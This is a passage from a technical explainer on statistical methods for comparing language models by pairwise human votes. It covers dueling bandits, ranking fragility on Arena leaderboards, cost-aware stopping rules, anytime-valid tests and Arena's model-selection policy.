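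Direct duels avoid the problem but require extra votes. For a leaderboard, the organiser can weight the votes so that every pair counts equally, but pairs with only a few duels will then add a lot of noise.

### When one candidate nearly always wins

Another difficulty arises even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. The logistic curve is steepest at equal scores and flattens as the difference grows, so a win rate near 100% hardly changes when the score difference does. The slope is p(1 − p), and the standard error of an estimated score difference after n votes is about

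$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

For two equal candidates, 100 votes give a standard error of 0.20 in the estimated log-odds that one beats the other. The same precision takes about 280 votes if one candidate wins 90% of the time, 2,500 at 99% and 25,000 at 99.9%.

This is harmless if the developer only wants to know which of those two is better, since a few votes would make that clear. But it greatly increases the number of votes needed when the developer uses a weak opponent to compare two strong candidates. Suppose A beats an old model 99.5% of the time and B beats it 99% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A would beat B in 67% of direct duels, and about 30 votes would show that A is ahead. Showing this through duels against the old model would take around 2,300 votes for each candidate.

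Misclicks add to the problem by making the gap between candidates look smaller. If voters misclick 2% of the time, a true win rate of 99.9% appears as 97.9%, and the apparent score difference falls from 6.9 to 3.8. Most of the weaker candidate's recorded wins would be misclicks.

The flattening of the curve, or saturation, also affects mathematical guarantees for dueling bandits. A regret bound is an upper limit on the total regret a method can accumulate, and its proof has to account for the least informative duels the method might run. Many proofs do this by multiplying the whole bound by κ, the largest value of 1/[p(1 − p)] among the possible duels. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, point out that κ already exceeds 22,000 if scores range from −5 to 5.

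Two methods can limit the damage, one from Ben Yahmed and colleagues and the other from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. Both favour pairs in which the two candidates look good and their score difference is still uncertain. Zhang, Li and colleagues first choose the candidate with the highest estimated score, then look for a promising opponent whose true score could be higher than estimated. Ben Yahmed and colleagues choose both candidates at once, by maximising the sum of their estimated scores plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference. The bonus is zero when a candidate faces itself, which discourages uninformative duels early on.

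Choosing two good candidates helps because their scores can't be far apart. If both are within 0.3 points of the best candidate, their scores differ by at most 0.3. Low-regret duels therefore fall on the steep part of the curve, where votes are informative. In the proofs, the penalty for saturation moves to a separate term that grows far more slowly with the number of duels.

That separate term can be very large. The table assumes that a candidate's score is a weighted sum of d = 10 features and lies between −5 and 5. It ignores constants and logarithms, and T is the number of duels. The last column shows roughly how many duels are needed before the bound falls below the regret from always choosing the worst candidates. Regret here is in score units, and Zhang, Li and colleagues add the two candidates' shortfalls instead of averaging them.

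| Bound | Growth of regret | Duels before the bound is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods | κd√T | 490 million |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | d√T + κd³ | 2.2 million |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | d√(BT) + d²B²κ², with B = 5 | 61 billion |

These are worst-case guarantees, and a method may do much better in practice. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, Ben Yahmed and colleagues' method had lower regret than most of the methods it was compared with and similar regret to one. The simulated votes followed the Bradley–Terry model, so this doesn't show how well the method works with misclicks or inconsistent preferences. Zhang, Li and colleagues warn that their method could require a lot of computation, because it refits the scores and searches over plausible alternatives in every round.

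For a developer with a short list of models, the practical remedy is to stop running duels whose result is nearly certain, though it takes some votes to identify them.

### What the proofs assume about each vote

Bandit proofs don't require the whole record of votes to be independent, which would be impossible if earlier votes influence which pairs people see. They assume that, for each new duel,

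$$P(i \text{ wins} \mid i \text{ and } j \text{ shown, all earlier duels and votes}) = p(i,j).$$

The method can use past results in any way to choose the pair. Once it has chosen, the earlier votes must not change the probability that i wins.

When the probability also depends on the prompt, the condition must include the prompt. Suppose, as before, that A wins 70% of votes on programming questions and 40% on letters. If a method learns this and starts using A mostly for programming, A's overall win rate will rise towards 70% even though A hasn't changed. The assumption holds within each type of prompt but fails for all votes combined.

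The assumption also fails if voters see the running totals and follow the majority. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform, and hid the platform's vote counts, dates and author names from its raters for similar reasons.

Even when the assumption holds, a simple average can be biased. Busa-Fekete and colleagues mention this possible bias but not its size or direction. Suppose A and B are equally good, and a method shows them to one person. If A loses, the method stops testing A. If A wins, the method runs one more duel and then stops.

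| Results for A | Probability | A's recorded win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1/2 | 0 |
| Win, then loss | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Win, then win | 1/4 | 1 |

If the method runs a second duel only when A wins the first, A's recorded win rate averages 0.375, although its true rate is 0.5. The average is too low because a second duel can offset a lucky first win but never an unlucky first loss. If the method instead runs a second duel only when A loses the first, the bias reverses and the average is 0.625.

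In both cases, the votes are fair. Under the first rule, A's expected number of wins is 0.75 and the expected number of duels is 1.5, so their ratio is exactly one half. The bias comes from dividing by a number of duels that depends on the results. Proofs can instead use the difference between actual and expected wins, which averages zero under any rule for choosing pairs.

One remedy is to choose pairs at random with known probabilities and weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's probability. A vote from a pair that had a 5% chance of appearing would count 20 times, so rare pairs can make the estimate very noisy. A simpler option is to set aside a fixed share of duels, say 10%, for pairs chosen without looking at earlier results, and to estimate win rates from those duels alone. However, some users will then see candidates that earlier votes suggest are worse.

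### Repeat voters and shared prompts

Suppose 100 users each cast 10 votes, and A wins 53% of the 1,000 votes. If the votes were independent, the standard error would be 1.6 percentage points, and A's share would be 1.9 standard errors above 50%. However, someone who likes A's style on one prompt will probably like it on the next, and this correlation would make the standard error larger.

Let ρ be the correlation between two votes by the same user, and let m be the number of votes per user. Each vote is correlated with the user's m − 1 other votes, so the variance of the overall average is larger than for independent votes by a factor of

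$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

If ρ is 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and the 1,000 votes count as about 357 independent votes. The standard error rises to 2.6 points, and A's lead falls to 1.1 standard errors. Even if each of the 100 users cast infinitely many votes, their votes would count as only 100/0.2 = 500 independent votes.

The correlation depends on how much of the disagreement comes from lasting tastes. In the earlier example where 55% of users always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, ρ is 1, and 10 votes from one person give no more information than one. A developer can estimate the correlation from how much users' averages vary. If each user casts 10 votes and the win rate is near one half, the standard deviation of users' averages would be about 16 percentage points with independent votes and about 26 with a correlation of 0.2.

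One person who votes many times can greatly reduce the information in a set of votes. Suppose 800 people vote once and one person votes 200 times, again with a correlation of 0.2 between votes from the same person. These 1,000 votes carry as much information as about 112 independent votes. If the developer limits everyone to five votes, the total drops to 805, but the information rises to the equivalent of about 800 independent votes.

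The same formula applies to prompts. If 100 people vote on each of 10 prompts and votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 votes provide as much information as about 48 independent votes. If A gives one unusually bad answer, it can lose most of the votes on that prompt. Using 1,000 different prompts with one vote each would avoid this, but the developer could no longer measure how much people agree about the same answers. The developer should treat slight rewordings of one prompt, or nearly identical responses, as one group, since the same flaw can affect them all.

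In *Too Good to Be Real?*, the same 100 people voted for the answer they preferred in each of 400 pairs. The paper takes the majority choice for each pair and reports the share of pairs that each AI system won. Each system had around 134 pairs, so the standard error for a share near one half is about 4.3 percentage points. Treating the roughly 13,400 votes on each system's pairs as independent would have given a misleading 0.4 points. Even the 4.3-point figure leaves out the uncertainty from using the same 100 people throughout, because a different group with different tastes might have reversed many of the results at once.

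A general remedy is to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole users or whole prompts instead of single votes. The resulting intervals are wider, but they reflect the actual amount of evidence. Resampling users requires knowing which votes came from the same person, which raises privacy concerns on a site that allows anonymous voting.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's effect on the difference between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and fitted the scores again. This refitting confirms the changes they report, although the method could miss a smaller set.

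In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. Removing three changed which models were in the top five. The leaders of other leaderboards were harder to dislodge:

| Leaderboard (human votes) | Votes removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
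| Webdev Arena (web design) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (80 fixed questions) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

A model's lead can be statistically significant even if removing a few of its wins, as a share of all votes, would erase it. If A leads B by two standard errors after 10,000 direct duels, it has 5,100 wins to 4,900, and removing 200 of its wins, or 2% of the votes, would erase the lead. After a million duels, erasing a lead of two standard errors would take only 0.2% of the votes. Two votes in 57,477 is a far smaller share than either, and the most sensible reading is that the top two models were tied.

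In both of those votes, a version of GPT-4 lost to a model ranked below 40th. Upsets have a large effect because a vote's pull on a score is proportional to the difference between the result and the predicted probability. If a model has a predicted 95% chance of winning a duel, a loss pulls on its score 19 times as hard as a win would.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's rankings may be more stable because it used experts and carefully designed questions. GPT-4's large lead over Claude-v1 could also explain the stability, since the researchers found that rankings are more fragile when scores are close. Rankings based on human judgments weren't consistently more or less fragile than those based on AI judges.

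The check took less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. If a leaderboard fails it, the organiser could list the models as tied. Deleting the influential votes would be a mistake, because removing only the surprising results biases the scores towards what the organiser expected. Huang and colleagues recommend getting clearer results in future by asking voters how confident they are and choosing prompts that bring out differences between models. The confidence question slows voting, and the chosen prompts may not resemble what people ask in everyday use.

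Close rankings are also easier to manipulate. Min and colleagues simulated dishonest voting using about 1.7 million past Chatbot Arena votes and found that a few hundred manipulated votes could improve a model's rank. Votes on duels between other models could help too, because the Bradley–Terry fit links all the scores. Manipulated votes don't average out, and adding honest votes only dilutes them. People who coordinate without meaning harm, such as fans or employees of one company, can have a similar effect.

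Possible defences include requiring voters to sign in, limiting how often they can vote and looking for suspicious patterns. Min and colleagues tested several defences and concluded that stronger ones are still needed. Each defence also has a drawback, since sign-in requirements deter casual voters and pattern detection can discard votes from honest people with unusual tastes. For a developer making a release decision, inviting a random sample of its own users and accepting one vote from each is safer than holding a public vote.

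## Spreading the comparisons and knowing when to stop

Ten candidates make 45 pairs, only nine of which include the best candidate. Suppose the best candidate beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the other nine are evenly matched. A developer who spreads duels evenly will then use four-fifths of them on pairs that don't help to identify the best candidate. The developer doesn't know in advance which nine pairs matter, but early votes give some indication.

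Best-arm identification methods use those early votes to choose later duels and decide when to stop. Below, δ is the acceptable probability of naming the wrong candidate.

### The least any method can spend

Gharat and colleagues derive a lower bound on the expected cost, assuming that one candidate beats every other more than half the time (a Condorcet winner). They consider one losing candidate, m, at a time. Ruling m out requires enough votes to distinguish the true preference matrix from an altered one in which m is the Condorcet winner. The smallest such alteration raises m's win rate to just over one half against every candidate that beats it.

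If m wins a share p of its duels against some stronger candidate, each of those duels provides on average this much evidence against a tie:

$$d(p,\tfrac12) = p\ln(2p) + (1-p)\ln\big(2(1-p)\big).$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between a vote's probability under the true win rate p and its probability under a tie. It is 0 for a tie, 0.020 for a 60–40 split and 0.37 for 90–10, and about 2(p − ½)² for close pairs.

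The expected evidence against each loser must reach at least ln(1/4δ), which is 3.2 when δ is 0.01. A duel counts against m only if m faces a candidate that beats it, so one duel can't count against two losers at once. The cheapest plan is therefore to find, for each loser, the opponent that provides the most evidence per unit of cost. If an answer from candidate i costs c(i), the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \;\ge\; \ln\frac{1}{4\delta}\;\sum_{m \neq *}\;\min_{n \text{ beats } m}\;\frac{c_m + c_n}{d(p_{mn},\frac12)}.$$

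Each losing candidate must be ruled out by comparing it with the opponent that requires the least effort, and the bound adds up that effort across all losing candidates. That opponent doesn't have to be the best candidate.

The sum has one term per loser, so ten candidates need nine informative pairs rather than all 45. The bound grows slowly as the error probability δ shrinks. Reducing δ from 5% to 1% doubles the bound, and reducing it further to 0.1% adds about 70%.

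Near-ties matter much more. If the best candidate beats one rival only 51% of the time, and no other candidate beats that rival more clearly, ruling it out takes at least 16,000 duels at δ = 0.01. This is a serious problem with paid judges. Yan and colleagues needed a different person for each repeat of a pair, so they considered it impractical to use methods that keep comparing two candidates until one wins. They used a modified version of an earlier tournament-like procedure to collect more than 10,000 judgments. A developer can also avoid the problem by deciding in advance to accept any candidate within, say, two points of the best.

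### A worked example

Gharat and colleagues illustrate the bound with three candidates. Candidate 1 beats candidate 2 in 63% of duels and candidate 3 in 65%, and candidate 2 beats candidate 3 in 60%. The table shows the minimum number of duels needed for each way of ruling out a loser at δ = 0.01. The last column gives the cost if an answer from candidate 1 costs 4 units and an answer from either of the others costs 1.

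| Loser | Opponent | Evidence per duel | Duels needed | Cost at prices 4, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.0342 | 94 | 471 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0457 | 70 | 352 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0201 | 160 | 320 |

If all answers cost the same, it is better to rule out candidates 2 and 3 by comparing each with candidate 1 than with each other. The bound is about 165 duels, with about 94 (57%) between candidates 1 and 2 and about 70 (43%) between candidates 1 and 3. Splitting duels evenly among the three pairs would take at least 280, because only a third would go to the closer contest between candidates 1 and 2.

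At the unequal prices, it is cheaper to rule out candidate 3 by showing that it loses to candidate 2. The plan now assigns 37% of duels to candidates 1 and 2 and 63% to candidates 2 and 3. It needs 254 duels instead of 165, but the minimum cost falls from about 823 units to 790.

Candidate 1 then wins by elimination, with almost no duels against candidate 3. Candidate 2 has lost to candidate 1, and candidate 3 has lost to candidate 2, so only candidate 1 can be the Condorcet winner, the candidate that beats all the others. This reasoning is valid only if a Condorcet winner exists. If candidate 3 actually beats candidate 1, the three form a cycle with no Condorcet winner, but the method could still name candidate 1.

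In this example the indirect route saves only 4%, so most developers would do better to test candidate 1 against candidate 3 directly. The choice is harder when prices differ more. If an answer from candidate 1 costs 19 units, the indirect route reduces the bound by a third, from about 3,290 to 2,200.

These costs include only the price of generating answers. If an answer costs 4 cents from candidate 1 and 1 cent from candidate 2 or 3, and a judge charges 36 cents, as in Yan and colleagues' study, a duel between candidates 1 and 3 costs 41 cents and one between candidates 2 and 3 costs 38. The direct comparison then costs much less overall, because it needs fewer than half as many duels. Differences in model prices matter mainly when voters are unpaid or answers are very expensive to generate.

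### An algorithm that follows the bound

The ideal shares depend on the win rates, which the developer doesn't know. Gharat and colleagues' algorithm estimates them as it goes, using an approach called track-and-stop that Garivier and Kaufmann introduced in 2016 for options with numerical payoffs. It works as follows:

1. Run one duel between every pair to get a first estimate of the preference matrix.
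2. Put the estimated win rates and the known costs into the formula for the bound, and calculate the share of duels that each pair should receive.
3. If any pair has had fewer than √t duels, where t is the number of rounds so far, run the pair with the fewest. Otherwise, run the pair that is furthest below its target.
4. Update the estimates and stop if the evidence for one candidate passes a threshold. If it doesn't, return to step 2.

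The √t rule protects strong candidates that lose their first few duels by chance. Without it, such a candidate might get no more duels, and the mistake would never be corrected. The rule accounts for a smaller share of the duels as the run continues.

The minimum of about √t duels per pair can still take up many duels when there are many candidates. With K pairs, spreading t duels evenly gives each pair t/K, which is less than √t until t reaches K². The algorithm would therefore spread its first 2,000 or so duels evenly for ten candidates (45 pairs), and its first 1.5 million for 50 candidates (1,225 pairs), regardless of the votes. It suits a short list much better than a large leaderboard.

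To decide when to stop, the algorithm compares two explanations of the votes. One is the best-fitting matrix in which candidate i is the winner, and the other is the best-fitting matrix in which j is. The logarithm of the ratio of their likelihoods is

$$Z_{ij} = E_j - E_i, \qquad E_m = \sum_{n \text{ ahead of } m} N_{mn}\, d(\hat p_{mn}, \tfrac12),$$

where N(m,n) is the number of duels between m and n, and E(m) is the total evidence that m is not the best. The algorithm names i as the winner once Z(i,j) exceeds the threshold for every other candidate j.

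Suppose the algorithm has run 1,000 duels in the equal-price example, in the ideal proportions, and the observed win rates match the true ones. The evidence against each rival is then about 19.6, so the votes are roughly 300 million times as likely if candidate 1 is best as if either rival is. But the threshold at δ = 0.01 is about 36, so the algorithm doesn't stop until around 1,850 duels.

The threshold is so high because the guarantee has to hold for every preference matrix with a Condorcet winner and at every point where the algorithm might stop. It also rises with the number of candidates.

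### Tests on Arena votes

Gharat and colleagues tested the algorithm on four sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, covering text, images, questions about images and web search. They simulated new duels using the recorded win rates as the true ones, so the votes were independent and real users' behaviour could not violate the assumptions. They set δ to 10⁻¹⁰, or one error in ten billion, and ran each method 100 times.

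| Method | Image generation | Text | Questions about images | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-aware, likelihood-ratio stopping | 2,823 | 21.5 | 77.0 | 1,015 |
| Same method, ignoring costs | 2,931 | 22.8 | 78.9 | 1,079 |
| Cost-aware, confidence-interval stopping | 1,461 | 12.8 | 42.6 | 973 |

Taking costs into account reduced the average cost by between 2.4% and 5.9%. The 99.7% confidence intervals for the two versions overlap on all four datasets, but intervals this wide can overlap even when a difference is real. The differences are about 2.9 standard errors for search, 2.6 for text, 1.7 for image generation and 1.0 for questions about images. The saving is probably real for search and text, where prices varied the most, but its size is uncertain.

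Adapting to the votes saved much more than adapting to the prices. A simpler method spread its spending evenly over all pairs and used the same stopping rule. It cost 3.4 times as much as the cost-aware algorithm on text and 4.7 times as much on questions about images. On the other two datasets, it would have cost more than ten times as much.

Changing the stopping rule also had a large effect. The third method in the table chooses pairs in the same way as the first, but stops when one candidate's win rate against every rival is clearly above one half:

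$$\hat p_{ij} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(\pi^2 N_{ij}^2 P / 3\delta\big)}{2N_{ij}}} > \frac12 \quad\text{for every } j,$$

where P is the number of pairs. This rule reduced the average cost by 40% to 48% on three datasets and by 4% on search.

### Why an optimal method can cost more

Gharat and colleagues proved that the algorithm with the likelihood-ratio rule is asymptotically optimal, meaning that its cost divided by ln(1/δ) approaches the smallest possible value as δ approaches zero. This is consistent with another rule having been cheaper, because the threshold also includes terms that grow more slowly than ln(1/δ). These terms disappear from the ratio in the limit, but they can account for most of the cost at any error probability a developer would choose.

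The next table shows this for the three-candidate example with equal prices. It lists approximate numbers of duels, ignoring chance variation and the duels that the √t rule requires.

| δ | Lower bound | Likelihood-ratio rule | Confidence-interval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 165 | 1,850 | 1,020 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,110 | 3,070 | 2,040 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 11,700 | 14,300 | 13,000 |

The likelihood-ratio rule needs 11 times as many comparisons as the lower bound at δ = 0.01, 2.8 times as many at 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.2 times as many at 10⁻¹⁰⁰. As δ shrinks, it will eventually need fewer comparisons than the confidence-interval rule, which uses a slightly cruder measure of evidence, but in this example it still needs more at 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In practice, the optimality result is a good guide to which pairs to compare, but not to when to stop.

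The confidence-interval rule also has a weakness, because it requires the winner to beat every rival directly. In the example with prices of 4, 1 and 1, it would require about 420 duels between candidates 1 and 3. The cost-aware targets give that pair no duels in the long run, so nearly all of those duels would come from the √t rule. If the algorithm followed the targets exactly, it would need around 178,000 duels to finish, compared with 2,900 under the likelihood-ratio rule. In practice, errors in the early estimates would give the pair some extra duels and shorten the run.

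This may be why the rule's average cost on image generation was so uncertain, with a 99.7% interval of 1,461 ± 907. A developer who uses this rule should focus duels on the pairs it requires, those between the apparent winner and each of its rivals. These direct comparisons also remove the need to assume that a Condorcet winner exists.

### Looking at the results more than once

Many developers use neither rule and instead keep checking an ordinary 95% confidence interval, stopping when it excludes a tie. The interval is designed to be checked once, after a number of votes chosen in advance, and each extra check adds another chance of finding a false winner. Suppose A and B are equally good and the developer checks after every 100 votes, up to 1,000. The chance that at least one of the ten intervals excludes a tie is about 19%, not 5%. With no limit on the number of checks, a false winner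 is certain to appear eventually.

*Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) measured a similar effect for leaderboards. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models and examined the ranking 200 times as results arrived. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% made at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs. Stopping when the ranking looks clear makes the error worse, because luck has often separated the models at that point.

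An anytime-valid method limits the probability of ever being wrong, however often the developer looks. One way to build such a method is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on A in every duel. If the gambler stakes a fraction λ of their current wealth each time, their wealth after n duels is

$$W_n = \prod_{k=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda x_k), \qquad x_k = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if A wins} \\ -1 & \text{if B wins.} \end{cases}$$

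If A is no better than B, these bets are fair or unfavourable, and the gambler's expected wealth can't exceed 1. The probability of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, a result called Ville's inequality. If it were higher, a gambler could profit on average from fair bets by quitting at 20. So the developer can check after every vote and declare A better once the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong.

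If A wins 60% of duels, the best stake is 20% of current wealth. The logarithm of the gambler's wealth then grows by an average of 0.020 per duel, which is the same d(0.6, ½) that appears in the lower bound. Since either candidate could be better, the developer can add a second gambler who bets on B and stop when either gambler's wealth reaches 40. That takes about 180 duels, roughly twice the 90 needed for a single look at a 60–40 split, but the developer doesn't have to fix the number of votes beforehand. If A instead wins 70% of duels, the same procedure takes about 60 on average.

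The developer won't know the best stake but can divide the money among several gamblers with different stakes. Khosravi and Huo use five stakes between 3% and 50% and average the results. To get an interval instead of a yes-or-no answer, the developer can set up a similar bet against each possible win rate and keep the rates that no gambler has made enough money to reject.

Both of Gharat and colleagues' stopping rules already allow for repeated checks. In the confidence-interval rule, the N² inside the logarithm comes from allotting the Nth look a share 6/(π²N²) of the permitted error. These shares add up to 1 over an unlimited number of looks. A developer who plans only ten evenly spaced looks can more simply use a 98.9% interval at each one, which keeps the overall error at 5%.

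Ranking many candidates requires a further correction for the number of comparisons. Khosravi and Huo describe existing work on duels that divides the allowed error equally among all ordered pairs. Fifty models make 2,450 ordered pairs, so each gambler would have to reach 49,000 instead of 20. For a given gap, that takes about 3.6 times as many duels.

Their own method partly avoids this drawback, but only for benchmarks on which every model answers the same questions, not for duels. It starts with every possible ranking, removes those that the results contradict, and reports only what the remaining rankings agree on. In a single check planned for halfway through the evaluation, it confirmed about as many differences between models as the best standard method. The developer can also drop a model early without breaking the guarantee.

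None of these corrections allows for people who vote repeatedly, so the simplest precaution is to bet on one vote per person.

### How Arena chooses which models to compare

A public leaderboard needs good estimates for every model, not just the best one, so it has less reason to stop testing the weaker ones. In the original Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues favoured pairs for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. If the standard error of a pair's win rate shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, an extra vote reduces it about eight times as much after 100 votes as after 400. They tested this rule on votes simulated from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to 213,576 real votes, so the test doesn't show how well the rule works when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

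The site, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, has changed how it selects models. Under the September 2025 version of its policy, LMArena (2025) showed a public model more often if its score was high or uncertain. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), each public model's chance of selection was "typically uniform", with increases for some new or leading models. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the uniform rule and allows adjustments to protect the leaderboard and the user experience.

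Every duel must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of duels must be between two public models. The rest can include an unreleased model that a company is testing privately, a practice described in the section on correcting a winner's score.

Selecting pairs uniformly is a slow way to find the best model. With 50 models, it would take about 490,000 votes to get 400 direct comparisons between the top two, though a Bradley–Terry fit can work with fewer. The earlier policy collected more votes on the top-ranked models, where they are most useful for choosing a winner, and also gave users better answers.

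Uniform selection does make the results easier to check. In an adaptive method, a few early votes can change which pairs people see later. Deb, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Dueling Bandits*, point out that two runs with the same underlying preferences can therefore compare different pairs, which makes the conclusions hard to reproduce or audit. Their methods round the estimates so that small differences rarely matter and both runs usually choose the same pairs. This guarantee comes with a large bound on regret. Under strong transitivity, the bound grows with K²/ρ², where K is the number of candidates and ρ is the permitted chance that the two runs differ. For ten candidates and a 10% chance, that factor is 10,000.

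The benefit of adaptive selection also depends on the goal. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that choosing questions at random could be about as good as choosing them adaptively for measuring one model's accuracy. With only one model, there are no losing candidates to drop, so adaptive methods lose their main advantage.

Before fitting its scores, Arena also weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often that kind of duel appears, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. This matters because, when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the fitted scores can depend on how often models meet, as shown earlier. The drawback is wider confidence intervals and more ties in the ranking. Suppose a model has 900 duels against one opponent and 100 against another, with results near one half. Giving the two opponents equal weight raises the standard error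 of its average win rate from 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points, so the 1,000 votes give only as much precision as 360 evenly spread ones.

According to Arena's policy, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however Arena sets the selection probabilities. This claim is more convincing when the probabilities are fixed than when they depend on earlier votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) tested 90% confidence intervals for the win rates of ten models. As selection became more adaptive, intervals that didn't weight votes by the inverse of their selection probability contained the true win rate less often. Only the inverse-weighted intervals remained valid, and the same pattern appeared under the 2024 Chatbot Arena rule.

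The weights in that test use each pair's probability of selection when it was chosen, whereas Arena's changelog describes weights based on how often duels appear. The two kinds of weights are nearly the same under uniform selection with many votes, but they can differ when past results influence the choice. A developer who wants both a quick winner and trustworthy win rates could use a partly random rule like one in the same paper, which gives 90% of duels to pairs that include a possible winner and chooses the rest uniformly from all pairs. Gharat and colleagues' algorithm chooses pairs deterministically, apart from ties, so inverse weighting can't be applied to its votes.

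Arena's rule for when to publish a score is less precise than its rule for choosing models. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on a public model, and usually more, until the model's rating "stabilizes", but the policy doesn't define that term. If a score appears stable partly by luck, publishing it then can make an ordinary confidence interval too optimistic. Arena won't pause or end a public model's test once it has begun, so the developer can't stop the test while the model is ahead.

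The source of the votes can change as well. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an experiment, begun in March 2026, that turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into duels. Arena started counting these votes in May. They reduced the uncertainty in the scores, but they came from longer and harder conversations than earlier votes. They also favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each of these two biases to its Bradley–Terry fit. Neither term adjusts for the harder prompts, so the change in prompts alone could change a model's score.

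## Learning while users are served

The search methods described so far account for the developer's cost of running a duel, but not for the duel's regret. When the voters are users, the developer has to find the best candidate while keeping total regret low.

This changes which pairs are worth comparing. In the three-candidate example from the previous section, candidate 1 beats candidate 2 in 63% of duels and candidate 3 in 65%, and candidate 2 beats candidate 3 in 60%. The regret of a duel is the average of the two candidates' gaps to candidate 1. The gap is 0.13 for candidate 2 and 0.15 for candidate 3.

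| Pair | Cost at prices 4, 1, 1 | Regret per duel | Evidence per duel | Evidence per unit of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 5 | 0.065 | 0.0342 | 0.53 |
| 1–3 | 5 | 0.075 | 0.0457 | 0.61 |
| 2–3 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.0201 | 0.14 |

Candidates 2 and 3 are the cheapest pair to test but the worst pair to show users, because both are worse than candidate 1. The cheapest plan in the previous section used 94 duels between candidates 1 and 2 and 160 between candidates 2 and 3, for a total regret of about 28.5. Comparing candidates 2 and 3 each directly with candidate 1 instead raises the generation cost by 4% but lowers the regret to 11.4.

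However, the winner isn't always the best opponent for ruling out another output. In the earlier matrix, A beats B and C in 51% of duels, and B beats C in 90%. A duel between B and C has a regret of only 0.01, and about ten of them would rule C out. It would take thousands of duels between A and C to do the same.

### Why regret keeps growing, but slowly

Suppose the developer expects T users. Settling on the wrong candidate would cause a loss proportional to T, so the chance of doing so has to shrink roughly as 1/T. The evidence needed therefore grows with ln T, and ruling out a worse candidate that wins a share p of its duels against the best one takes about ln T / d(p, ½) duels.

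With a million users, that means about 400 duels against candidate 2 and 300 against candidate 3, with a total regret of 49. With 10,000 users, the regret is about 33. Regret grows by only about half when the number of users grows a hundredfold, because nearly all of the extra users see only candidate 1.

Regret grows with the number of candidates, K, because there are more losers to rule out. According to *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015), earlier work had shown that regret must grow at least in proportion to K log T.

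### Relative upper confidence bounds

A simple way to approach this limit is to give each candidate the benefit of the doubt until the votes rule it out. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, applied this idea to duels. Their method, RUCB, assumes that a Condorcet winner exists and repeats four steps:

1. For every pair, calculate an optimistic win rate, u(i,j) = p̂(i,j) + √(α ln t / N(i,j)), where t is the round, N(i,j) is the number of duels so far and α controls the amount of optimism. A pair with no duels gets a value of 1.
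2. Remove any candidate whose optimistic win rate against some other candidate is below one half. Pick a champion at random from those that remain.
3. Choose the opponent with the highest optimistic win rate against the champion. The champion's win rate against itself is exactly one half, so it can also be its own opponent.
4. Run the duel and record the vote.

Suppose 300 duels have produced the following results, and α is 0.51.

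| Pair | Duels | First candidate's win rate | Added optimism | Optimistic rate, first | Optimistic rate, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 150 | 0.60 | 0.139 | 0.739 | 0.539 |
| 1–3 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.171 | 0.871 | 0.471 |
| 2–3 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.241 | 0.841 | 0.641 |

RUCB rules out candidate 3 as champion because even its optimistic win rate against candidate 1 is 0.471, which is below 0.5. The champion is therefore candidate 1 or 2. If it is candidate 1, the optimistic win rates against it are 0.5 for candidate 1 itself, 0.539 for candidate 2 and 0.471 for candidate 3, so RUCB chooses candidate 2 as the opponent. If it is candidate 2, RUCB chooses candidate 1, which has the highest optimistic win rate against it, at 0.739. Either way, the next user sees candidates 1 and 2.

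If candidate 1 keeps winning 60% of these duels, candidate 2 drops out after about 160 more. Candidate 1 then becomes its own opponent, so in practice the system shows one answer and doesn't ask for a vote. However, the ln t in the formula keeps rising, so without further duels candidate 3's optimistic win rate would return to one half at around round 2,550, and RUCB would test it again. These occasional retests make regret grow logarithmically.

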